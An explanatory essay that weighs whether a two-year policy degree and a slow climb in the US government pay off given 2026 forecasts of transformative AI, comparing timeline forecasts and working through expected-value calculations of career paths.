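# Do government policy careers pay off before transformative AI arrives?

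## What the question is and what it depends on

AI policy is the work of deciding how governments regulate, fund, buy and restrain artificial intelligence. People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have often urged one another to work in it, preferably inside government. Senior government posts can take ten years or more to reach, and many of these people now expect AI to transform society sooner. They disagree about whether a government career is still worth starting.

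A 23-year-old American considering a policy career in late 2026 could start a two-year master's degree in public policy in autumn 2027 and join the civil service in the middle of 2029. If she then needs ten years to reach a position with decision-making authority, she gets there in 2039, in her mid-thirties. Or she could start a job in January 2027, perhaps as a research assistant at a think tank or an organiser for an advocacy group. That job would carry far less authority than the 2039 position, but she would hold it during the years when, on some forecasts, AI systems take over the work of building their successors.

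### Transformative AI and timelines

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition depends on AI's effect on the world, so a system that outdid every living mathematician would not qualify if offices, farms and armies carried on much as before.

The probability of such a change depends a good deal on how large it must be to count. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. It asks them to place AI on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance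 of being at level 8 by 2040, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. That implies a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2040 if the Industrial Revolution ranks with electricity, but 35% if it ranks with agriculture.

Many forecasters prefer to predict when AI research will be automated, meaning that AI systems can do the research that improves AI without human researchers, because this is easier to date. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that each company could then deploy the equivalent of about ten million researchers and might make five years of progress in one. If he is right, transformative AI follows soon after. If experiments, chip supply or slow adoption delay it, it could arrive years later.

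A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and it is most useful as a set of probabilities over dates. In August 2026, the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, estimated when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Brendan Halstead gave 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That leaves 20% for the five years in between and 20% for later or never, the two figures that someone with a ten-year plan most needs to know. A median alone wouldn't show them, because two people can share a median of 2030 while one gives 5% to dates after 2040 and the other gives 30%.

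The group's best-known work, *AI 2027*, is a scenario, a detailed story of one way events might go. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall pace was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. The year in the title was therefore close to one person's median at that time.

"Short timelines" is the view that transformative AI, or full automation of AI research, will probably arrive within about five years.

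### Kinds of policy work

Civil servants are career government employees who stay when the administration changes. They mostly carry out policy that others set, but 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. For instance, US civil servants at the Bureau of Industry and Security administer the export controls on advanced chips. The usual route up is the policy ladder, which runs from a degree through an entry-level post and promotions to a senior decision-making post. It is slow enough that 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step, though people with expertise from elsewhere can join higher up.

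Elected leaders choose political appointees, who normally leave with them. Because appointees shape strategy, the same organisation rates their jobs as generally more impactful than civil service ones. But appointees almost always need ties to the party that holds the White House, and jobs in the most sought-after offices, such as the National Security Council, tend to go to people with long-standing relationships in government. Getting an appointment therefore depends on election dates as well as merit. A new president takes office in January 2029, a few months before the 23-year-old would finish her degree.

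Legislative staffers work for lawmakers. In Congress, personal staff handle everything that one member's office deals with, while committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting. Staffers commonly start in a member's office and move to a committee. Nearly all of these jobs are partisan, and a past donation to one party can shut a person out of jobs with the other. Staffers have influence because lawmakers don't have time to master every subject and rely on people they trust.

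A think-tank analyst studies policy from outside government, publishes reports and briefs officials. Some think tanks, the most famous of which is RAND, also do research under contract for federal agencies. People move between think tanks and government throughout their careers, often when their party loses power. Many think tanks hire non-citizens, but most federal employers do not.

Advocates press for particular measures by meeting lawmakers and their staff, suggesting wording for bills, and trying to build public support. They don't need a security clearance or a master's degree, and they can say things in public that an official cannot. But someone in government still has to put the measure into a bill or a rule.

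### Why policy careers have rewarded patience

Policy careers depend heavily on career capital, the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make later work more effective. Employers often require or strongly prefer an advanced degree for senior roles, and having one can let people enter the bureaucracy at a higher level. Getting a security clearance can take many months. Building contacts takes longer, and 80,000 Hours notes that it is not unusual for someone trying to enter a new policy area in Washington to have twenty or thirty informal conversations. Reputation comes last, because officials consult people whose judgement they have seen tested.

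All of this is an investment whose benefits come late. It is worthwhile when a person has many years to use what she has built, and when decisions in those years matter about as much as decisions now. Someone who wants to improve pension policy can count on both, but for AI policy both are in doubt.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier throughout 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the dates moved only slightly earlier. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive during 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers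 alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The main cause was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). They attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been below 4%.

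Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in that report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), and OpenAI's own study later that month found only a small increase on a similar measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular forecasts with records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the length of task AI can reliably finish there grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The blogger thezvi thinks the shift towards earlier dates is right, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

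The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is at the other end of the range. Its AGI (artificial general intelligence) must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree such a system exists before 2100. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of a date before 2039. The panel answered in April and May, months before the METR report. It may also underestimate how fast AI is progressing. Its experts expected the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months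 of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Misjudging a benchmark date by some months does not show that 2050 is wrong, since the Institute's definition requires far more than good benchmark scores.

Metaculus, a site that pools forecasts from the public, has questions about two less demanding milestones. The median forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) was at one point April 2027, with the middle half of the probability between January 2026 and June 2030. Because that range starts in January 2026, the forecast is probably older than the others here and a poor guide to what the site's users expected by late 2026. The second question, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, requires a single software system and ties the definition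 to established benchmarks. Metaculus calls this an "arguably somewhat lower bar" than parity with humans in an adversarial test.

People at AI companies tend to name early dates. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. In late November 2026, Inc. Russia reported that Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, had raised his probability of AGI before 2028 from 50% to 65%. AGI forecasts are hard to compare because the term is not always defined. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027" and no definition, and asks how anyone could score it a year later.

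Set against the 23-year-old's route through a master's degree and the civil service, the dates look like this:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Where she would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 | Applying for or beginning the degree |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Between her two years of study, or a year into her first post |
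| Clark, as Qureshi reports | Automated AI research | 60% by end of 2028 | In her second year of study |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, on the demanding definition | 2050, if before 2100 | Eleven years into a senior post |

The rows cover different questions, so they don't necessarily conflict. Someone could accept a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still doubt that AI will outdo professionals in every desk job, at a tolerable price, before the 2040s. The AI Futures Project also forecasts what happens if nobody deliberately slows development. Some policy workers are trying to slow it, and if they succeed, the dates will be later.

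### What the answer turns on

Whether the 23-year-old should take the degree depends on four quantities. The first is when she would have influence, and how much she would have at each stage. Todd points out that a new graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, so two people with the same timeline can sensibly choose differently.

The answer also depends on when the decisions that shape the outcome of AI are made. Decision importance is the share of those decisions that falls in a given period, and it need not peak when a milestone arrives. thezvi distinguishes the arrival of a capability from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the course of events. That point could come before the public notices anything or well after automated research begins.

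The third factor is the role of government in those years. The US government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and over key parts of the chip supply chain. Knowing when companies will automate their own research would not by itself tell us whether officials would use that power in time or still hold it afterward.

Finally, the answer depends on what she would do instead. Her counterfactual effect is the difference between what happens if she takes a post and what would have happened without her, including what the next applicant would have done in it. The same comparison applies to the think-tank or advocacy job and to the two years she would spend on the degree.

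## The case against a ten-year climb, premise by premise

For someone like the 23-year-old, the case against the degree and the civil service has four premises:

1. People in government gain most of their influence only after years of promotion.
2. Transformative AI will probably arrive before a newcomer has climbed that far.
3. Influence that she gains after its arrival is worth little.
4. Other work on AI risk would give her influence sooner.

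So the ten-year climb is a poor bet.

All four premises make claims of fact, about promotions, AI progress, the power of governments and the jobs open to her, but two judgments in the argument also depend on her values. Whether later influence is "worth little" depends on what she wants to achieve as well as on what officials can still do. Whether the climb is a "poor bet" depends partly on how she weighs a small chance of great influence against a good chance of a little. Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. "Probably" leaves some chance that AI comes late, and the climb could still be worth it if a senior post would be valuable enough in that case.

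People who defend government careers attack the argument in different places:

| Reply | What it attacks | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Early influence | Premise 1 | Junior people can shape AI policy within a year or two |
| Openings after a crisis | Premise 1 | A shock can give a prepared adviser influence without the promotions |
| Later arrival | Premise 2 | Transformative AI will take longer than the early forecasts suggest |
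| Option value | The step from "probably" to "poor bet" | Skills and contacts will pay off if AI comes late |
| Lasting role of government | Premise 3 | Officials will still make important decisions during and after AI's arrival |
| Weak alternatives | Premise 4 | Technical research or work on companies may not succeed in time either |

### Influence comes late

The argument challenges advice that was standard until recently. *Working in US AI policy* (2019), from 80,000 Hours, urged a significant number of people to build expertise for work on the potentially catastrophic risks of AI. *The career and the community* (2019), by the AI safety writer Richard Ngo, addressed effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. It advised most of them to spend at least the first few years of their careers building career capital rather than trying to do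 good directly. This advice makes sense if they will have time to use that capital.

Premise 1 holds only if influence rises steeply with rank. In most policy areas it probably does, since Washington is fairly hierarchical about age and job title. A reader commenting on *Your goal isn't really to get a job* suggested that junior policy staff are mostly "seen and not heard". The reader thought AI was an exception because the technology is new and Congress will listen to young people who understand it. The reply was that young people can do well in policy but should first earn trust by doing excellent work.

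Promotion is only one source of delay. Siméon Campos argued in late 2022 that governments themselves would be too slow to help much if AGI arrived before 2030. He thought politicians act only when their voters care, so advocates first have to shift public opinion, and a big enough shift would probably take more than seven years. He put a 70% chance on national policy having no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030. By "strong" he meant something like forcing companies to keep their most advanced models isolated from outside networks during training, so the 70% includes futures in which milder laws do some good. He also acknowledged that policy workers could be very useful if they stopped governments from making things worse.

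Campos preferred to focus on influencing the companies. If AGI came before 2030, he expected it to come from one of the fewer than fifteen firms already trying to build it, and fifteen firms are easier to influence than fifty. Each researcher there who came to take the risks seriously would probably work more on safety and less on making AI more powerful. He was 75% confident that corporate governance, meaning the way companies control their own AI development, deserved more attention if AGI came before 2030 than if it came later. He did not claim a 75% chance that it beats government work. If AGI came after 2030, he leaned towards working with national governments, for example as a civil servant or politician.

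His objection applies to more than premise 1. The 23-year-old can avoid slow promotion by working for a member of Congress or by joining an agency later at a higher level. She can't avoid a slow policy process so easily, because it delays everyone who wants a new law, including the think-tank analyst and the advocate. If Campos is right, the job she could start in January 2027 would face the same delay unless it focuses on companies.

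His critics thought he underrated governments. One commenter compared AI with cyber warfare, which many people in the 1990s and 2000s expected private firms to lead. Contractors still do much of the work, but states directed the largest attacks. The commenter expected governments to fund, regulate and direct advanced AI in a similar way, and pointed to the safety requirements in the EU's AI Act, then a draft.

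Campos replied that national governments can be ambitious on subjects nobody is following, but that when many people care about a subject, as he expected they would about AI, governments do the least that will satisfy voters and other key interests. This seems a weak basis for his forecast, because satisfying frightened voters may require governments to do a great deal. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* has since counted 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes the White House intervening in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without specific legal authority.

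### Transformative AI arrives first

The 23-year-old would reach a senior post in 2039, so for her, premise 2 means that transformative AI will probably arrive by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2040 support this if the Industrial Revolution ranks with electricity, but contradict it if the Industrial Revolution ranks with agriculture.

Reed reports that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work) could arrive within two to three years. Irving is mainly unsure whether AI will stay much better at tasks with easily checked answers than at tasks that need judgement and long-term planning.

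Someone can also consider transformative AI urgent without accepting premise 2. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney repeats Joel Becker's plea to economists to treat AI with the urgency of the Second World War or COVID, and says it applies equally to most people in policy. Becker claims there is more than a 10% chance that AI will surpass humans at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years. A 10% chance is a good reason for a government to prepare, but the 23-year-old would still have up to a 90% chance of finishing most of her climb first.

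People disagreed in the comments on Campos's post about how she should use such probabilities. Campos had sorted strategies into those for AGI before 2030 and those for AGI after it. One commenter objected that, given the uncertainty, nobody can defend having "a timeline" instead of a spread of probabilities. The commenter argued that moving a median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points, so two people with different medians should often act alike. The commenter worried most about risky strategies adopted to beat an early deadline. These look good to someone who is sure of the date, but on a more balanced view, the gains if AI comes early may not make up for the losses if it comes late.

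Campos agreed about the movement as a whole. Although he expected AGI fairly soon, he wanted funders to hedge, for instance by paying for AI safety work in China that would matter most if AGI came later. But he thought planning for the whole range of possible AGI dates was too demanding for an individual, or even an organisation. He thought a person should choose one date and aim to have solved her part of the problem by then.

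The commenter's arithmetic depends on how spread out the forecast is. Halstead puts 20% on the five years from 2030 to 2035, or about four points a year, so delaying his whole forecast by two years would lower his probability of arrival by January 2035 by only about eight points. Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive during 2027. Delaying their forecast by two years would cut their probability for 2027 to zero, because 2027 would get the probability they now give 2025. A two-year delay therefore matters much more under a forecast as narrow as theirs.

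Campos is right that the 23-year-old has to specialise, since she can't be a full-time student and a full-time advocate at once. But before choosing, she can consider how the degree and the 2027 job would each turn out if AI transformed the world in 2029, 2035 or 2050, and how likely each date is. Campos's advice to funders also raises a problem for his advice to individuals. A funder can hedge against late arrival only if some people are willing to do work whose benefits come late, and a 23-year-old with forty working years ahead of her is a more natural candidate than a 50-year-old.

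### Influence afterwards is worth little

Premise 3 is partly the claim that most of the decisions that shape the outcome will already have been made when she becomes senior. In August 2026, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, supported something close to this by contrasting two ways to plan a policy career. In "normal-mode" planning, a person earns about two "impact points" a year for thirty years or more, perhaps rising gently with seniority. In "superintelligence mode", a handful of critical periods may account for most of her lifetime impact, and she can't reliably predict when they will come. The writer thought a six-year PhD was perfectly defensible in the first case but close to insane in the second.

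Suppose someone would have two points of impact a year over a thirty-year career, or sixty in total. If she spends the first six years on a PhD that raises her to three points a year afterwards, the remaining twenty-four years give her seventy-two, so she does better with the PhD. Now suppose that fifty of the original sixty points can only be earned in the next four years. She misses them because she is still a student, and even if the PhD raises the remaining ten points by half, she ends up with at most fifteen.

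The argument against a ten-year climb assumes that the decisive months will come early, as well as close together. If they came in 2041, an official who had been climbing since 2029 would be better placed to use them than almost anyone else. The writer rules this out by forecasting that the next one to four years will be critical. On that forecast, AI systems will likely be able to fully automate AI research in around four years, with about a 10% chance of this within one. The case against the PhD is therefore no stronger than the forecast.

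The same writer had begun to doubt that predicting a date for superintelligence was useful at all, because a date implies that everything before it will be calm. This supports the case against the climb, since companies and governments might settle the main questions by 2032 even if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2040, after the 23-year-old has become senior.

The writer was less definite about the period afterwards than premise 3 requires. The writer thought people might agree to hold off on automating AI research, or superintelligence might kill everyone, bring a utopia in which AI does the remaining work, or leave a great deal for humans to do, and concluded that it would be very difficult to plan a career around such a world. That is a good reason to discount the value of a senior post in 2039, perhaps heavily, but not to zero. If people agreed to hold off, for instance, officials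 would presumably have to negotiate the terms and check that companies and other countries kept to them, and a senior post would then be worth more than it is today.

Watney's view of AI policy is also hard to reconcile with the premise that a few periods will decide it. He expects AI to affect foreign policy, taxes, labour, healthcare, education, legal liability and much else. Because nobody knows how fast capabilities will advance, he favours building capable institutions and adopting measures that keep options open. If AI policy is a long series of decisions across many departments, many may remain to be made in 2039, provided that governments still make them.

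Her values also affect which picture she should plan around, so two people who agree on every forecast could still disagree about premise 3. If she cares only about preventing extinction or a permanent loss of human control, the early decisions matter most, because by 2039 the danger may have passed or a disaster may have happened. If she also cares about who receives the wealth that AI creates, or how governments treat people who have lost their jobs to it, she has more reason to want influence later.

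### Other work pays sooner

People were debating the alternatives to policy work well before the current forecasts. In 2018, Ngo and Ben Pace held a public discussion in Berkeley about the value of going into AI policy and strategy. Ngo was optimistic and Pace was pessimistic. Pace said he had spent no more than 20 to 30 hours thinking about policy as a career. Ngo set out both positions in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. Pace edited the account and endorsed its wording of their disagreements, but did not consider it a full statement of his view.

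Pace believed that the effects of small groups have become heavy-tailed since the Industrial Revolution, meaning that a few extreme successes account for most of the total, as with wealth but not height. He concluded that people should put significant effort into learning to pursue high-variance strategies, which usually fail but occasionally succeed on a huge scale. He thought AI policy was a poor place to find such successes or to learn how to look for them.

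Ngo replied that success does not always mean impact. If Facebook had not become the leading social network, MySpace would have, so Facebook's founders changed the world less than their fortunes suggest. He also argued that governments are unusually powerful levers because they are large and can compel people to act. Many of the largest successes he could think of, including the eradication of smallpox and the development of the internet, depended on governments. Ngo pointed out that influencing governments is very hard, as Pace might object, but so are most routes to extreme success.

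They disagreed partly because Ngo gave more weight to long timelines and to a slow takeoff, a gradual advance from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. He expected that "in a few decades" AI systems less generally intelligent than humans would cause political and economic shocks, and that panicking governments would then turn to advisers who had been preparing for years. This part of his case is much weaker for someone who expects automated AI research by 2030, because she can't count on having those decades.

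They also disagreed, independently of their timelines, about what would make AI safe. Ngo thought that researchers would probably find a technical solution, but that there was only about an even chance of the careful oversight most solutions would need, which makes government or something like it the bottleneck. Pace thought a technical solution unlikely, but expected that companies or governments would probably use one well if someone found it, which makes research the bottleneck.

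Ngo's point about MySpace applies to the 2027 advocacy job too, since the next applicant might do it just as well. The work must also produce results in time, which is harder than starting soon. *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) argues on these grounds against relying on technical research, citing a disturbingly high chance that researchers won't have solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, by the time superintelligence arrives. The post favours policy work, specifically advocacy for regulation that would pause or slow AI development. Irving also wants to slow development, to leave time for a much broader range of alignment research. Short timelines can therefore be a reason to go into policy, although they favour advocacy now over a senior post in 2039.

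How much risk to accept is a separate question. Campos put 75% on the claim that the best strategies will have more variance if AGI comes before 2030. For example, he would fund a crucial organisation with good founders now instead of waiting two years for ideal ones. A comment on *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* suggests that people might disagree about this because, if safety means crossing some threshold, those who think we are already above it should avoid risks and those who think we are below it should take them. Another commenter answered that raising the chance of survival is good from any starting point, and others pointed out that small groups acting boldly have often made the world worse. The argument for variance doesn't clearly favour the quick job, because if transformative AI will probably come before 2039, the climb is itself a high-variance bet that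 would probably bring little influence but might bring a great deal.

### Avoiding government, or avoiding slow routes into it

The four premises support the conclusion that people worried about AI should avoid ten-year routes into government, but not that they should stay out of government altogether. They concern the time a newcomer spends waiting for promotion, and a legislative staffer who helps draft an AI bill in 2028 hasn't had to wait. The stronger conclusion also needs Campos's claim that governments are too slow to help, or Pace's that policy offers few big successes. Campos would apply his claim only if transformative AI arrives early.

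The August 2026 writer reached the weak conclusion and advised doing ordinary policy work now while keeping the contacts and flexibility to act when events speed up, and reconsidering the plan every few months. The writer had seen many people who knew very little become top experts on a narrow policy question within twelve months.

80,000 Hours now gives similar advice in *Why AGI could be here soon*. It suggests that people with some work experience typically spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work. People at the start of their careers might get an entry-level job or a fellowship right away, and otherwise should expect to spend one to three years preparing.

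A two-year master's degree fits within those three years. The 23-year-old could take the degree and still avoid the ten-year climb, as long as she left in 2029 for a job that let her work on AI policy immediately, rather than one chosen mainly for the promotions it might bring by 2039.

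## Calculating the payoff when the arrival date is uncertain

The 23-year-old can compare the degree with the 2027 job by estimating how much good each would do in every period of her career and adding the periods up. For any career path:

value of the path = the sum, over all periods, of (decision importance × leverage × effectiveness)

Decision importance is the share of the decisions shaping the outcome that are made in a given period. Leverage is how much one unit of her work changes the outcome if transformative AI arrives in that period. Effectiveness is how many units of work she does on that path in the period, which a degree, a promotion or good contacts can raise. The three numbers are multiplied, so a period adds nothing if any of them is zero. This happens if she is an excellent official but nothing remains to be decided, or if she is still a full-time student while the decisions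 are being made. The units are arbitrary, so the results are meaningful only as a ratio between two paths.

Trevor Levin (2026) proposed multiplying decision importance by leverage to get a single set of weights, which he called the DIAL distribution ("Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage"). His essay for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, *Timelines to what?*, uses a two-year master's degree in public policy as an example.

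### Where the three numbers come from

Levin thinks that people who ask about timelines should usually be asking when governments, companies and others will make the most important decisions. Some have probably happened already. Others will come shortly before or after someone builds an AI that could wipe out humanity. If humanity survives, it will still have to decide how to use AI to improve, protect or expand its civilisation.

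For numbers, Levin relied on the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose views imply roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt tends to place the important decisions later. In a conversation with Levin, he endorsed placing something like 15% of the total importance of decisions before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% after 2036, so about 60% falls after 2032. These are one researcher's rough guesses, reported second-hand, and Levin does not explain how Greenblatt reached them.

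Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a given timeline turns out to be right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. Suppose the 23-year-old thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive after 2036 as before 2029, but that her work would change the outcome five times as much in the early case. She should then give the early case two and a half times the weight of the late one, even though it is less likely.

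Taking arrival between 2029 and 2036 as the baseline, Levin gives work three times as much leverage if AI arrives earlier and a third as much if it arrives later. His reasons are that few people are working on the problem now, and that it is easier to plan for a near future because the important companies and politicians are already familiar. Forethought disputes that early arrival always offers more leverage.

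Effectiveness varies most from person to person. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that many people in AI safety are still junior and gaining influence quickly, so they would be more influential if AI came later. A commenter on the essay suggests a table with kinds of work as the rows, arrival periods as the columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell, even if only high, medium or low. The formula needs a similar table, with one person's possible careers as the rows.

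### Why a median date misleads

In Levin's example, the student would study from January 2027 to December 2028 and then have 40% more impact a year than if she had gone straight into an entry-level policy job. He assumes the degree makes no difference after 2036, because the rest of her résumé will count for more by then, and that her annual impact is otherwise constant.

Suppose her median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033, and she treats it as a deadline. Without the degree, she works for seven years and has 7 units of impact. With it, she works for five years at 1.4 units a year, which also comes to 7 units.

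The tie holds only if AI arrives at the end of 2033. If it arrives at the end of 2028, she loses two years of impact and gains nothing from the degree. If it arrives at the end of 2036 or later, she comes out 1.2 units ahead, because eight years at 1.4 units add up to more than ten years at 1. Two forecasts with the same median, the end of 2033, can therefore favor opposite choices. If the chances are 20% for the end of 2028, 35% for the end of 2033 and 45% for the end of 2036 or later, the degree gains her 0.14 units on average. If 20 percentage points move from 2033 to 2028, it loses her 0.26 units on average. When Levin replaced his single date with a probability for each four-year presidential term, the degree came out slightly ahead.

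*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, by an adviser at 80,000 Hours, warns against reading a median forecast as a deadline. It uses a Metaculus forecast for AGI with a median of July 2027. Metaculus users gave only a 7% chance to 2027 itself, a 41% chance to dates more than six years away, and a 9% chance that the milestone had already been reached. If it hadn't, the chance that AGI was more than six years away was 41 in 91, or 45%. So if work after AGI were worthless, a person who started her career six years late because of a PhD would keep roughly 45% of its value, whereas a July 2027 deadline would imply that she kept none. The delay would be worthwhile if it made her a little more than twice as effective.

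The 45% is a rough estimate of the chance that she starts work before AGI. How much she then achieves depends on how much longer AGI takes. The adviser thought it very unlikely that later work would be worthless. The adviser also thought such forecasts were so unreliable that people should spread their probabilities over a wider range of dates than Metaculus did.

Levin once made the mistake himself. In a footnote to *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (2022), he estimated that delaying a policy career by one year reduces its lifetime impact by 10–20%. He assumed twenty years until transformative AI and about four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling the person's impact. Four promotions would multiply her impact by about 81, and the year she loses by starting late is one of her highest-impact years. If she spent four years at each level, her final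 year would supply about 17% of the total.

Todd replied that this works only if AI is certain to arrive in twenty years. If twenty years is the median, there is a 50% chance that AI arrives later, when she would be most productive. He suggested using a constant yearly chance of arrival instead. A yearly chance of 3.5% gives about a 50% chance of arrival within twenty years, and 6.5% gives about 50% within ten. He then tried a 5% yearly chance, with productivity growing by 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level. On those assumptions, a one-year delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%, so a year of preparation would be worthwhile if it made her about 7% more effective afterwards.

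Levin accepted the correction but thought a constant 5% annual risk was too simple, since the conventional view in 2022 was that the risk would stay lower for about a decade and rise in the 2030s. Todd then tried 2% a year for ten years followed by 7%, and the loss from the delay rose to 8%. So the exact shape of the forecast mattered much less than whether it had a tail.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* offers a method somewhere between a single date and a full sum. The reader writes down her probabilities for AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042. She makes a plan for each year as if she were certain of it, and estimates how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Then she multiplies each estimate by the probability of its year and works towards the plan with the highest product. ("Argmax" is mathematicians' shorthand for the option that gives the highest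 value.)

This is quick, and it makes her imagine a late arrival as seriously as an early one. But it counts each plan's payoff only in the year the plan is designed for. Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 30% chance each for 2032 and 2042. Her 2027 plan would achieve 10 units if AGI came in 2027, 1 in 2032 and none in 2042. Her 2042 plan would achieve 12 units in 2042, 6 in 2032 and none in 2027. The method favours the 2027 plan, by 4.0 to 3.6. Weighting each plan's payoffs by probability and adding them across all three years favours the 2042 plan, by 5.4 to 4.3. The post partly allows for this by suggesting a blend of the three plans, especially for people who are averse to risk.

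### Levin's master's degree

Levin then replaced arrival dates with Greenblatt's figures for decision importance. The student who takes the job straight away has an effectiveness of 1 in every period, so she scores 15 + 25 + 20 + 40 = 100. The student who takes the degree scores nothing before 2029, then 1.4 × 25 = 35, 1.4 × 20 = 28, and the same final 40, for a total of 103. Levin considered this 3% advantage more decisive than the one from arrival dates alone, but it is small compared with the likely errors in the inputs.

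Multiplying by leverage reverses the result. The period before 2029 rises from 15 to 45, the two middle periods stay at 25 and 20, and the period after 2036 falls from 40 to about 13. These are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13% of the new total, as Levin reports. He gives these weights and names the winner at each step, but the scores in the table are new calculations from his figures.

| | Before 2029 | 2029–32 | 2033–36 | After 2036 | Total |
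|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision importance | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Job now | 15 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Degree first | 0 | 35 | 28 | 40 | 103 |
| Leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | ⅓ | |
| Importance × leverage | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 | 103.3 |
| Job now, with leverage | 45 | 25 | 20 | 13.3 | 103.3 |
| Degree first, with leverage | 0 | 35 | 28 | 13.3 | 76.3 |

With leverage, getting the degree first yields about 0.74 times as much as starting work immediately. If importance spreads evenly within each period, one year of work has a weight of 22.5 in 2027 or 2028 and 6.25 in 2029–32. Each year of work missed for the degree is therefore worth 3.6 years of ordinary work after graduation. Levin similarly argues for starting sooner with less training, comparing it to reaching a fire immediately "with a less powerful hose".

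To break even, the degree would have to make her 100% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Without the leverage weights, 33% would be enough. Levin's figure of 40% lies between the two, so whether the degree breaks even depends on his leverage weights.

He says the figures are quite possibly "totally wrong". He took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. His only defense of them is that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as the arguments for lower ones.

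These leverage estimates could be far off without changing the result, though. Leverage after 2036 doesn't affect which student comes out ahead, because both are equally effective by then. The result depends on the ratio of leverage before 2029 to leverage in 2029–36, and the degree loses if that ratio is above 1.2. Forethought calculates that, if humans avoid an AI takeover, the future will be worth 30–50% more if automated AI research arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by 2027. Levin's factor of 3 covers only how far her work would reduce the risk, so adjusting for the value of the future means dividing it by 1.3 to 1.5, which gives a ratio of 2 to 2.3. The periods don't match exactly, but on those figures the degree would still lose, with a payoff 0.82 to 0.86 times that of the other path.

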